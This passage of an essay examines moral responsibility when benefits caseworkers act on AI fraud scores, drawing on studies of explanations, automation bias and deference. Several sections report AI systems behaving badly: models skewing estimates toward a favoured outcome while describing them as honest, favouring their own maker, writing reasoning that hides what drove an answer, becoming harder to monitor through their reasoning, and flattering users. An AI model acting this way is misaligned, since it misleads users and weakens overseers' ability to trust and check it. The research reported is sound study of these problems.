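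*From Bias to Positionality* cites evidence that models do not always follow their constitutions or the positions stated in their system prompts, so reading every instruction would not reveal all of their values. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) looked for these values directly by changing a detail that should not affect a model's answer and checking whether the answer changed. They define a model's values as preferences that reflect some general principle, and infer them from what the model states or does.

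In one test, a user asks how many spots there are on all living giraffes and mentions a bet that will send money to a good cause if the estimate falls on one side of a threshold. Most models shifted their estimates towards the side that would trigger the donation. In one example, the estimate had to be below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million, then revised this in steps to 36 million, while the summary of its reasoning repeatedly described the estimate as honest. Qwen models were more likely to state openly that they were aiming for the donation. In a more realistic test, Claude models gave a lower probability that the "AI bubble" would burst when the user was considering investing in Anthropic, their maker, than when the user was considering OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias towards their own maker.

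Betley and colleagues warn against treating these results as a ranking, partly because they developed most of the tests on Claude models. Many of the effects were small, some of the tasks were artificial, and none involved high stakes. In an exploratory experiment, however, models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient, which is worrying for a benefits office. An assistant with a slight leaning for or against certain claimants might search one family's file for an innocent explanation a little longer than another's. The caseworker would have no reason to suspect this, and the developer, who never chose the leaning, might not either.

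### Rulebooks have values too

A sceptic might reply that every tool and every rulebook embeds values. A paper rule that stops payments after three undeclared deposits also embeds a judgement about how much an honest family's rent matters. Caseworkers have their own leanings, and Amsterdam's old process, which relied on people, wrongly investigated women more often than men. Software is even an improvement in one respect, because an office has to write down the threshold it wants, such as 0.9, whereas a caseworker's own threshold is unrecorded and may vary from day to day.

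These points show that embedded values are not by themselves a loss of moral control. A minister who deliberately sets the cost ratio can still have meaningful human control, in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's sense, over software that applies the ratio as set.

But the caseworker can read a rule about three deposits. She can see that it was not written with a grandmother's loans in mind, argue for an exception, or tell the family which paragraph to challenge. "High risk" gives her nothing comparable to argue with, and learned models are also hard for anyone to interpret. The people who wrote the rule also knew they were making one, whereas many of the choices described above were made only because the files were free, the cost data were tidy, or the sample needed balancing. The minister's defence is therefore not available for such choices, including a threshold that a programmer left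 at its default.

A threshold also affects more people than one caseworker does. A harsh caseworker affects only the families assigned to her, and a colleague might treat the same family more leniently, but a threshold applies to every family at once. That consistency is good if the threshold is right, but if it is wrong, it removes the variation between decisions that might have alerted someone to the mistake.

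These are differences of degree, and an organisation can reduce them by writing down its choices. Amsterdam could say which fairness measure it had chosen and why, so its critics had a specific choice to dispute. France's social security agency, by contrast, confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias.

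## How well must people understand a system to answer for it?

Philosophers usually hold that a person is morally responsible for an action only if she had enough control over it and knew enough about what she was doing. They call the second requirement the epistemic condition, or knowledge condition. A caseworker who signs a suspension because of a score of 82 may be entirely free to refuse, but it is harder to say whether she knows enough to answer for her signature.

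The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) explains the condition with an example. John presses a button on the wall of a fitness centre, which starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. It appears that to be blameworthy, he must be aware of what he is doing, what makes it wrong, its possible consequences, and some alternative. Philosophers dispute the details of all four. On consequences, some think John must have foreseen a broken arm in particular, while others think he need only have foreseen that somebody might get hurt. Many require only that he could reasonably have foreseen the harm.

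On the less strict views, the caseworker needs to know roughly what suspension does to an honest family and how likely this family is to be honest. She does not need to predict this family's eviction. Because the software affects her estimate of this family's honesty, she also needs to know roughly how far she can trust its score.

Ignorance doesn't always excuse people from blame. If John threw away the booklet that explained the buttons, he may be to blame for not knowing what they did. Suppose a manager in the benefits office deletes, without reading it, the supplier's warning that its model is out of date. Some philosophers, including Michael Zimmerman, would blame him for the resulting errors only if he knew that deleting the warning was wrong. If he didn't, they would look for an earlier act that left him ignorant and ask whether he knew that act was wrong, repeating the step as needed.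 Their argument would excuse many people we ordinarily blame. Critics reply with the example of a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and serves the wrong food. She seems blameworthy even though she never thought of the allergy, and if she weren't, people could escape blame by taking care not to think. The critics' view suits an office better because officials have a duty to find things out, but it doesn't settle what they can find out about a trained system.

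### When the law changes

Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues see two obstacles here, which they call traceability and limits of application. The limits arise because a trained system is reliable only in situations like those it learned from. No rule marks where those situations end, because only the training examples define them.

Suppose the benefits office trained its fraud model under a law that required families to declare all the money they received. A new law lets families receive up to 300 a month from relatives, as gifts or loans, without declaring it. It also opens the benefit to self-employed drivers, who hardly appear in the old files.

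The drivers' incomes fluctuate more than any in the model's training data, but the model still scores each driver. Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues compare this kind of failure to the 2008 financial crisis. Analysts had modelled markets with bell curves, which worked near the average but were grossly inadequate for extreme events, which were rare in the data.

The grandmother's money causes a different failure. Whether the family broke the law now depends on who sent a deposit, and the model has no input for the sender. In terms of messes and problems, the mess has changed and the system is still solving last year's problem. An engineer could set an alarm for incomes outside the range of the training data, but it would not go off here, because the deposits look the same as before. Suppose that 700 of every 1,000 families the model flagged had broken the old rules, and that 300 of those had done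 so only by accepting help from relatives. Under the new law, 400 of the 1,000 are at fault, so the model's reliability has dropped from 70 to 40 percent without any change to the software.

Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues conclude that a person has to keep checking whether the problem has changed. That seems right. But they also write that developers must train a system on samples covering every situation in which it might operate. No office could do that, and we don't ask it of caseworkers, who also meet new situations. A more practical requirement is that somebody knows which situations the testers covered and sends the others to a person.

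### What a developer can know

The other obstacle is opacity, and how serious it is depends on the type of system.

In a rule-based expert system, programmers write down what a specialist would do as rules, such as "if undeclared deposits exceed 500, suspend". They can find the rule that stopped a payment and rewrite it when the law changes. But they cannot foresee every circumstance, so the rules will sometimes give the wrong result.

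A neural network learns its behaviour from examples and stores it as a large set of numbers. The developer has access to all of these numbers, can score any file, and can measure how often the scores are wrong on files set aside for testing. But she usually can't explain how the numbers combine to produce a score of 82. She also can't edit a line of code to update the network when the law changes. She needs new examples, and on the first day of a new law nobody has investigated any cases under it.

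If a system keeps learning in use, people cannot rely even on the record of its behaviour, because a system tested in March may have changed by June. Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues link this problem to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Strictly, the problem comes from learning after release, since a developer can train a system by reinforcement, stop the learning, and then test it like any other system.

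Their comparison did not include language models. A developer can keep the numbers inside a language model fixed too, but the model accepts almost any text, so tests cover a tiny part of what users will type. Most products also choose words partly at random, so two identical files may receive different letters. Unlike the other systems, a language model can produce reasons in fluent prose, which makes it look like the most transparent of the four.

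Developers have two main ways to make an opaque system easier to understand. They can build a model simple enough to read, such as one that adds points for eight listed facts. Or they can keep the complex model and add a method that estimates which inputs contributed most to each output, so that a caseworker sees "three undeclared deposits" beside the score. A readable model is safer where it is accurate enough, because an official can spot an item that a new law has made obsolete. An added explanation is calculated separately from the score and can be wrong. *Artificial intelligence for perioperative precision in surgical oncology*, a medical review, warns that maps showing which parts of an image influenced a model do not necessarily reveal causal reasoning or guarantee a correct result.

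### Do explanations help people catch errors?

An explanation is useful to the caseworker if it helps her tell a good score from a bad one. Some of the better evidence on whether explanations do this comes from medicine. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists judged skin images with an AI system's prediction alone and then with explanations as well. Their average accuracy rose from 79.9 to 82.7 percent. The gain was unlikely to be due to chance, but while 34 doctors improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

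Other specialists gained less. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 percent. Adding explanations raised it to 88.5 percent, but this further gain was not statistically significant. A wider review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found 13 studies that measured the effect of explanations on performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and fell in two.

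Averages like these can hide what happens when the system is wrong, which is when the caseworker most needs help. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they were given a biased model and its explanations, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. That figure combines the harm from the model with any effect of the explanations, so it does not prove that the explanations lowered accuracy further.

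Results outside medicine are mostly similar. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, which is no measurable difference. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants who saw only predictions relied somewhat more on the accurate ones. Adding explanations from a language model increased reliance on inaccurate predictions at least as much as on accurate ones, and decisions did not improve. Medical researchers use the term "white box paradox" for the danger that a persuasive explanation can create unwarranted trust even when the advice is wrong.

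Experience with AI may protect people somewhat from trusting its wrong suggestions. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that people who had not used AI before trusted suggestions with written explanations 76.7 percent of the time when the AI was right and 73.3 percent when it was wrong. For people with experience, the figures were 51.1 and 36.9 percent. The researchers did not test these results statistically. The task matters too. Across the three studies in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), language-model explanations were associated with the best recovery from AI errors in one task and the worst in another, although the differences in the second task could have been due to chance.

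The material behind the advice did seem to help people. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 online workers to judge claims with an AI fact-checker. For each of eight claims, participants saw a verdict and a certainty score, and could open the two documents the system had relied on. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a third got neither. Participants in all three groups chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research on each claim.

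Participants accepted 73 percent of the correct verdicts and 36 percent of the wrong ones, and explanations made no significant difference to either. They cited the documents as a basis for their decisions more often than anything else. But 83 percent of those without explanations opened every document, compared with 55 and 57 percent in the two groups that received explanations, so explanations apparently took the place of some checking. Warren and colleagues had put the documents one click away on the same screen. In earlier studies that offered links to outside sources, only 10 to 28 percent of people followed them. A benefits office that wants its staff to check bank records should probably put the records next to the score.

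### Does written reasoning show what drives the answer?

Many language models now write a passage of reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before the final answer. If it faithfully recorded how the model reached its answer, the caseworker could read it as she would a colleague's notes.

Anthropic tested this in an April 2025 experiment, described in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), by giving two models clues to the answers of test questions. When a clue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. The researchers then rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the clues, and the models often produced false justifications for those answers. In the benefits office, a stray note reading "supervisor suspects fraud" might tip an assistant towards suspension while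 its written reasoning mentioned only the deposits.

Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning without them. It compared a model's answers to pairs of opposite questions, such as whether place A is south of place B and whether B is south of A. In one example, the model answered "no" both times and gave a plausible argument each time. The second time, it set geography aside and claimed that "south of" has no meaning for places on different continents. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

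Failing to mention a hint is not always deception, or even an error. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, whose reply Exame also reports, showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the mention test counted as faithful by other measures, so the figures of 25 and 39 percent probably overstate the problem.

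In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) asked the narrower question of which reasoning steps matter. They had small models solve mathematics problems, then restarted each solution 50 times from every step and counted how often the model reached the same answer. One solution contained two nearly identical remarks about looking for a mistake. The earlier one changed nothing, but the later one uncovered a wrong sign and raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52 to about 94 percent. When other language models had to identify the important steps from the text alone, they fell well short of what was achievable. A caseworker reading a model's reasoning would face the same difficulty and could easily give most weight to a sentence that had no influence on the result.

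Developers also check a model's written reasoning for signs that it is about to do something harmful, and call a model *monitorable* to the extent that these checks work. In its *Safety overview* of 3 September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, then its newest model, was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Most of this evidence came from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection. In OpenAI's general evaluations, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol.

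The trend may continue. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicted that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable, though it relied on measures that its researchers call imperfect. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, likewise found that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. Fortune (2026) reported fears among safety experts that companies will adopt designs whose reasoning steps people can't read at all. There is some evidence that extra training can help. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe rewarding a model for reasoning that is informative about its output. This improved monitoring in all three experimental models whose reasoning had become less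 monitorable, but whether it would do so in a large commercial model is an open question.

### Is an explanation necessary?

Brand and Nannini (2023) argue in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?* that a person who endorses an unexplained output has given up her agency. Their example is a bank employee deciding on a loan. If she looks at the applicant's income and debts and adopts the principle of lending to people who can repay, the decision is hers. But if she approves whatever an opaque system recommends, her only reason is that "the AI said so", and she acts as an instrument of the system. The argument draws on Christine Korsgaard's view that a duty binds people who share reasons and could change places. The applicant can demand a fair hearing because she would owe the employee one if their positions were reversed. Software cannot change places with anybody, so the employee must hold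 the reasons herself. Explanations let her examine the system's reasons and adopt or reject them.

One reply is that people already depend responsibly on things they cannot explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before pharmacologists discovered how it relieves pain, and patients accept the judgement of surgeons whose reasoning they can't follow. Both rely on trials and track records. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* similarly argues for verifying systems over explaining them. *AI agents in Alzheimer's disease management* takes a middle position, proposing that AI be held to the standard of explanation we expect of human reasoning. It cites a review which found that an accurate but opaque system can be acceptable for low-risk screening, while high-risk interventions need a full justification.

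The reply defeats part of Brand and Nannini's claim. Suppose independent testers have found that 95 of every 100 families with a score like this one had cheated. A caseworker who acts on this finding has a fairly good reason, so her decision is not arbitrary. She can also foresee roughly what will happen if she always follows the score, so she meets the part of the knowledge condition that concerns consequences.

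But the comparison with medicine is weaker than it looks. The fraud model's 95 percent figure may no longer hold after parliament amends a statute, whereas aspirin's effects don't depend on the law. A patient usually takes a drug's risks for her own benefit and can decline it, but the family bears the risk of a wrong suspension to protect public money, without being asked for its consent. A surgeon can also answer for her own advice, which software can't do. If the parents ask why their payments stopped, telling them that "95 in 100 families like yours have cheated" gives them nothing to contest. Tested reliability can justify an office in using the score to choose which files to open, but it is a much weaker justification for taking away a family's rent money.

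Brand and Nannini seem right that a decision against a particular family needs a reason about that family, one that an official can state and defend. But given the experiments above, I think they are mistaken to look for that reason in an explanation of the software.

The deposits may all have come from one restaurant on the last Friday of each month. That pattern is a reason to suspect they were wages, whether or not the model used it. The caseworker can find it in the bank records, much as Warren's participants found their reasons in the documents.

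If the model had picked out this family because of its nationality, the caseworker might check the records, find a sound reason there, and never learn that the office searches foreigners' files more often than other people's. Someone who knows a good deal about what drives the scores has to test for that across thousands of cases. The caseworker doesn't need to know as much, but she should know what the score predicts, how often it is wrong for families like this one, and whether anyone has tested it since the law changed. Checking each file also takes time, which the office may have bought the software to save. And a score built from many faint patterns may correspond to nothing she can find in the records. In that case she has grounds to ask the parents for documents, but not to stop the rent money.

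## What happens to human judgement when the system only advises?

A caseworker can always overrule a system that only advises her. When she sees a score of 82 and a suggestion to suspend payments, she can keep paying, look for facts the software lacks, or decide that fraud is not the family's real problem. Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues therefore think that any loss of moral agency here comes from a "renunciation" by the person who decides. In their view, the system only makes this renunciation easier, through four pressures: simplification, speed, justification and authority.

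### Four pressures on one caseworker

Simplification starts with the screen, which shows the score, three undeclared deposits and a button marked "suspend". The grandmother's letter is in the scanned post, two menus away. The caseworker can open it, but she will only look for it if she suspects that something is missing from the screen. She can easily treat what she sees there as the most relevant information, or the only information.

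Speed matters because she has, say, 40 files to close in an eight-hour day, which leaves twelve minutes for each. Reading six months of bank records takes half an hour, and accepting the suggestion takes a few seconds. She can investigate a handful of files properly, but she has to pick them before she knows what is in them.

The caseworker has to justify her decision only if she goes against the system's recommendation to suspend payments. If she clicks "suspend", the file closes. If she clicks "keep paying", she has to enter her reasons, which her supervisor reads every Friday. She can point to the recommendation if she suspends an honest family, but if she keeps paying a family that cheated, she alone is responsible for the mistake.

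The threshold formula for suspending payments shows how much expected blame can change a decision. An official who thinks that suspending an honest family is nine times as bad as missing a fraud should suspend only if the probability of fraud is above 0.9. If she also expects to be blamed for a missed fraud, and the blame matters eight times as much to her as the fraud itself, the weight she gives to missing one rises from 1 to 9 and her threshold falls to 9 / (9 + 9), or 0.5. This happens even though the software and her view of what honest families deserve stay the same.

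The system gets its authority from the ministry that chose it, the experts who approved it, and the head of office who introduced it to the staff. A caseworker who rejects its advice is disagreeing with all of them about something they have supposedly studied. A caseworker still in a probationary period will probably feel this more than one about to retire.

Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues did not test these four pressures, which would be hard to separate in a real office. A caseworker with too many files, for example, may also have an anxious supervisor. Experimenters have mostly studied automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output when other evidence shows that it is wrong. All four pressures could produce this bias.

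### Wrong advice and professional judgement

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. *Black Box Warning*, an article on infectious-disease medicine, cites an argument by the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to work through what they have. It also cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), attributes such errors to how people divide limited attention. On this account, a caseworker who trusts the score may be saving her twelve minutes for something else, which is sensible as long as the score is right.

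Researchers in Pakistan tested this with a language model between June and August 2025. The 44 doctors in their study, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the doctors got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 percent of participants chose to consult ChatGPT.

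Reviewers who did not know which advice a doctor had received scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. Doctors with unaltered advice averaged 84.9 percent and those with flawed advice 73.3 percent, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The first group's preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases and the second group's in 76.1 percent. The second group received flawed advice on only three of its six cases, so the loss on those three was probably about twice the average, or 28 points. These doctors had no supervisor's list to worry about, and they had training on this danger. No group worked without AI, so we cannot tell from the trial whether flawed advice was worse than none.

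Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, compared doctors with and without help from CORA, a system they built. CORA searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and shows its sources beside its answer. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries answered 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing CORA's answer. They also judged whether each source supported that answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. After seeing CORA's answers, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

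In 48 decisions, the physician's initial answer was right and CORA's was wrong. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these. They did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of CORA's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad sources at random, so physicians who already doubted themselves may have been readier to see support in the sources. Even so, the physicians who gave up a correct answer had looked at the evidence.

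Showing the bank records next to the fraud score is therefore only partial protection. Suppose the system cites the regulation on undeclared income and links to the deposits. Both are real, but the system has wrongly treated a grandmother's loan as income, and the citation makes that inference seem more reliable than it is.

Experience helps, but less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

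| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did nearly equally well when the advice was good, so a hospital that measured performance only while the system was working normally would have seen little difference between beginners and veterans. With bad advice, veterans did more than twice as well as beginners but still got over half of the mammograms wrong. However, the experimenters had made up the suggestions, and users might soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases.

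The evidence on speed is more mixed than Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues suggest. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, with AI advice and sometimes under time pressure. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a clinical threshold. They corrected an error in 29 of these cases and abandoned a sound judgement in the other 38. The harmful switches made up about 7 percent of assessments both with and without time pressure, but the estimates were further from the truth under pressure. The researchers had too little data left for formal tests, so this is only a hint that time pressure makes the errors worse without making them more frequent.

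That 7 percent can't be compared directly with the higher figures from the mammogram experiment, because they have different denominators. Chanda's physicians gave way to wrong advice in 17 of the 48 cases where they had been right and CORA wrong, which is 35 percent of those cases but only about 2 percent of all their decisions. Similarly, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports only 12 cases of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer in 5,264 AI-assisted readings. The AI was wrong just 120 times, so the rate among its errors was about 10 percent. The low overall rates are reassuring where AI errors are rare and scattered, but in a benefits office a change in the law can produce hundreds of them in the same week.

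People can also resist good advice. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on language models as second opinions, cites a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, though GPT-4 alone did very well. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers checked whether a chatbot's output showed up in the notes of doctors who had used it in practice. A classifier could barely distinguish these notes from those of doctors without the chatbot. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show how the doctors would have handled a serious error.

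In benefits work, the best evidence so far favours the software. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested caseworkers at non-profit organisations on questions about programmes such as food stamps. Caseworkers answered 49 percent correctly without a chatbot, and suggestions that were at least 96 percent accurate raised this by 27 percentage points. Nava, which developed such a chatbot, reports 125 caseworkers in what appears to be the same trial. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that the gains were largest in the hardest cases, and that use of the chatbot tended to decline during a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles. In a randomised trial in child protection, Grimon and Mills (2025) found 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for child injuries when workers had support from an algorithm (*Better Together?*). An office that refused all such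 help to protect its staff's judgement would leave families worse off.

Better warnings can reduce the harm of AI advice while keeping some of its benefit. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors worked on six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other. Some of these doctors may have thought harder when they saw a red light, while others may have just trusted the three models over ChatGPT. Although this difference hardly matters to a patient, it matters for moral ownership, because a caseworker who obeys a warning light has no more reason of her own for a decision than one who obeys a score.

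### Advice about right and wrong

Most of these experiments use questions with known correct answers. A doctor who misreads a mammogram can later learn that she was wrong. But when the caseworker asks a chatbot whether it would be fair to stop the family's payments, there may be no later event that shows her she was wrong.

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked people whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Participants first read advice from ChatGPT, which had argued for different sides on different occasions. Their judgements moved towards the advice they received, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated its influence. If caseworkers are like these participants, their own accounts are not a reliable guide to whether software affects their decisions.

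An opinion about an imaginary dilemma has no consequences for the person giving it, but in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to keep and how much to give to the Against Malaria Foundation. They discussed the decision with a language model or another person. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed how they divided the money on average. One possible reason is that the researchers told the model to stay on the subject but didn't tell it which choice to favour. If it nudged some people to give more and others to keep more, it could have changed many decisions without changing the average.

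Chatbots tend to side with the person asking. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms a user's actions and self-image. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every one of these posts, but on average the models said the writer was not at fault in 51 percent of cases.

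Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants imagined themselves in a conflict of this kind and read either a flattering response or one that agreed with the forum. Those who read the flattering response rated themselves about two points more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also 28 percent less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising or changing their behaviour.

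In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The effects were smaller but in the same direction. Those who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its responses as better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. An exploratory analysis found that the flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, which may explain the effects.

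Cheng and colleagues measured intentions and did not check who apologised afterwards. They also had no group without a chatbot, so some of the difference between flattering and critical advice may come from the critical advice making people more contrite. Still, users' preference for flattery is a serious problem, because they will not reliably complain about advice that makes them worse at seeing somebody else's side. A caseworker who types "I have to suspend this family, am I being too harsh?" may get praise for her care with public money and very little about the family's rent, and she would probably find the answer helpful.

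### What people hand over in ordinary conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined how people use a chatbot when no experimenter has set the task. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

They study *situational disempowerment*. A person is disempowered in this sense to the extent that her beliefs about reality are false, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Their example is somebody deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. She might know about the species but, under pressure in the conversation, adopt the view that economic needs come first, although this is not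 what she believes. Or she might see the facts and value the forest, but let the chatbot write her public comment to save time and submit something that misstates her position.

These categories closely parallel beliefs, desires and intentions, so the study gives a rough idea of how often people hand over each element of a choice. The match isn't exact, because a value judgement is an assessment, not a desire, and Sharma and colleagues rate actions, while Bratman writes about commitments to act. They also measure each person against that person's own values, whatever those are. By this standard, a caseworker who suspends immigrants' payments out of dislike for them might be fully empowered, although moral reasons play no part in what happens to the families.

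Since a transcript seldom reveals a user's real values, the researchers mainly rated the *potential* for distortion. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest in each category as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severity ranges from mild, for a user who occasionally asks for the chatbot's opinion on a moral question, to severe, for one who systematically hands over moral judgement.

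Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements and for distorted actions was rarer, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Sharma and colleagues point out that if 0.076 percent of conversations have severe potential for distorted beliefs, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily.

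The rates also varied by subject. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with about 5 percent of those about health or about society and culture, and less than 1 percent of those about software development, which made up about 40 percent of all use. People seem to surrender their judgement most on the most personal questions, although these are also the ones they have most reason to want advice on.

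In most of the cases, users had asked for what Claude gave them. Their beliefs became distorted more often because Claude agreed with them than because it invented facts, as when it confirmed a user's suspicion that relatives and officials were conspiring against them. In the value-judgement cases, users asked whether they were wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them, and Claude gave verdicts such as "toxic" or "narcissistic", which users seldom disputed. In the action cases, Claude often wrote complete messages to partners or relatives, and users appeared to send them unchanged.

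Some transcripts showed that harm had followed. In 0.048 percent of conversations, the researchers found signs of beliefs that users had adopted, and in 0.018 percent they found signs of actions that conflicted with users' values. Some users came back regretting a message they had sent that Claude had drafted, and the phrase "it wasn't me" recurs in the researchers' summaries. This is close to what Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues mean by a loss of ownership. The users had chosen to send the words and would have to answer for them, but they did not recognise the choice as theirs. The researchers found no such evidence for value judgements in the main sample, which may only mean that people whose judgement has shifted don't notice or don't report it.

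Sharma and colleagues studied user approval in a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumb up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got above-average ratings in all three categories. So did conversations in which users had actually adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average when users' value judgements or actions had gone against their own values, probably because the researchers often identified these cases by expressions of regret. Training a model on immediate approval could therefore reward conversations that users later regret. However, when the researchers tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, it neither clearly encouraged nor clearly discouraged such responses.

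Among interactions that users rated, the share that was flagged rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why. Users may have become more trusting, or the kind of people who rate conversations may have changed.

All these figures are best treated as rough. They measure the potential for distortion, which may not lead to actual distortion, and somebody who defers to sound advice may be better off for it. The classifier agreed with human raters to within one level more than 95 percent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and calling a moderate case severe would still count as agreement. The researchers saw only single conversations, so they could not follow users who came back the next day or regretted a message for months. The users were also one company's consumers, mostly without a supervisor or a quota, so the study provides little evidence about how often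 officials hand over their judgement at work.

### Skills that need practice

In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), the philosopher Shannon Vallor raised a longer-term worry that goes beyond particular decisions. Historians of work use "deskilling" for what happened to craftsmen when machines took over the difficult parts of their trade. Vallor argues that the same could happen to moral skills, such as noticing what matters in a situation and working out a fitting response. Following Aristotle, she holds that people acquire these skills only through repeated practice in real situations. If technology takes away too many opportunities to practise, people may lose these skills or never develop them.

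For Vallor, virtue requires both moral skill and caring about acting well. A caseworker who sincerely wants to be fair may still lack the skill to notice that a deposit arrived two days after the rent was due, which suggests that somebody was helping the family. Vallor does not think that moral skill will inevitably decline. The same technology could give people more or better practice, for example if the office used old cases to train new staff before they saw any scores.

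There is some evidence that professional skills decline in this way. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without the AI. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload might explain part of the fall.

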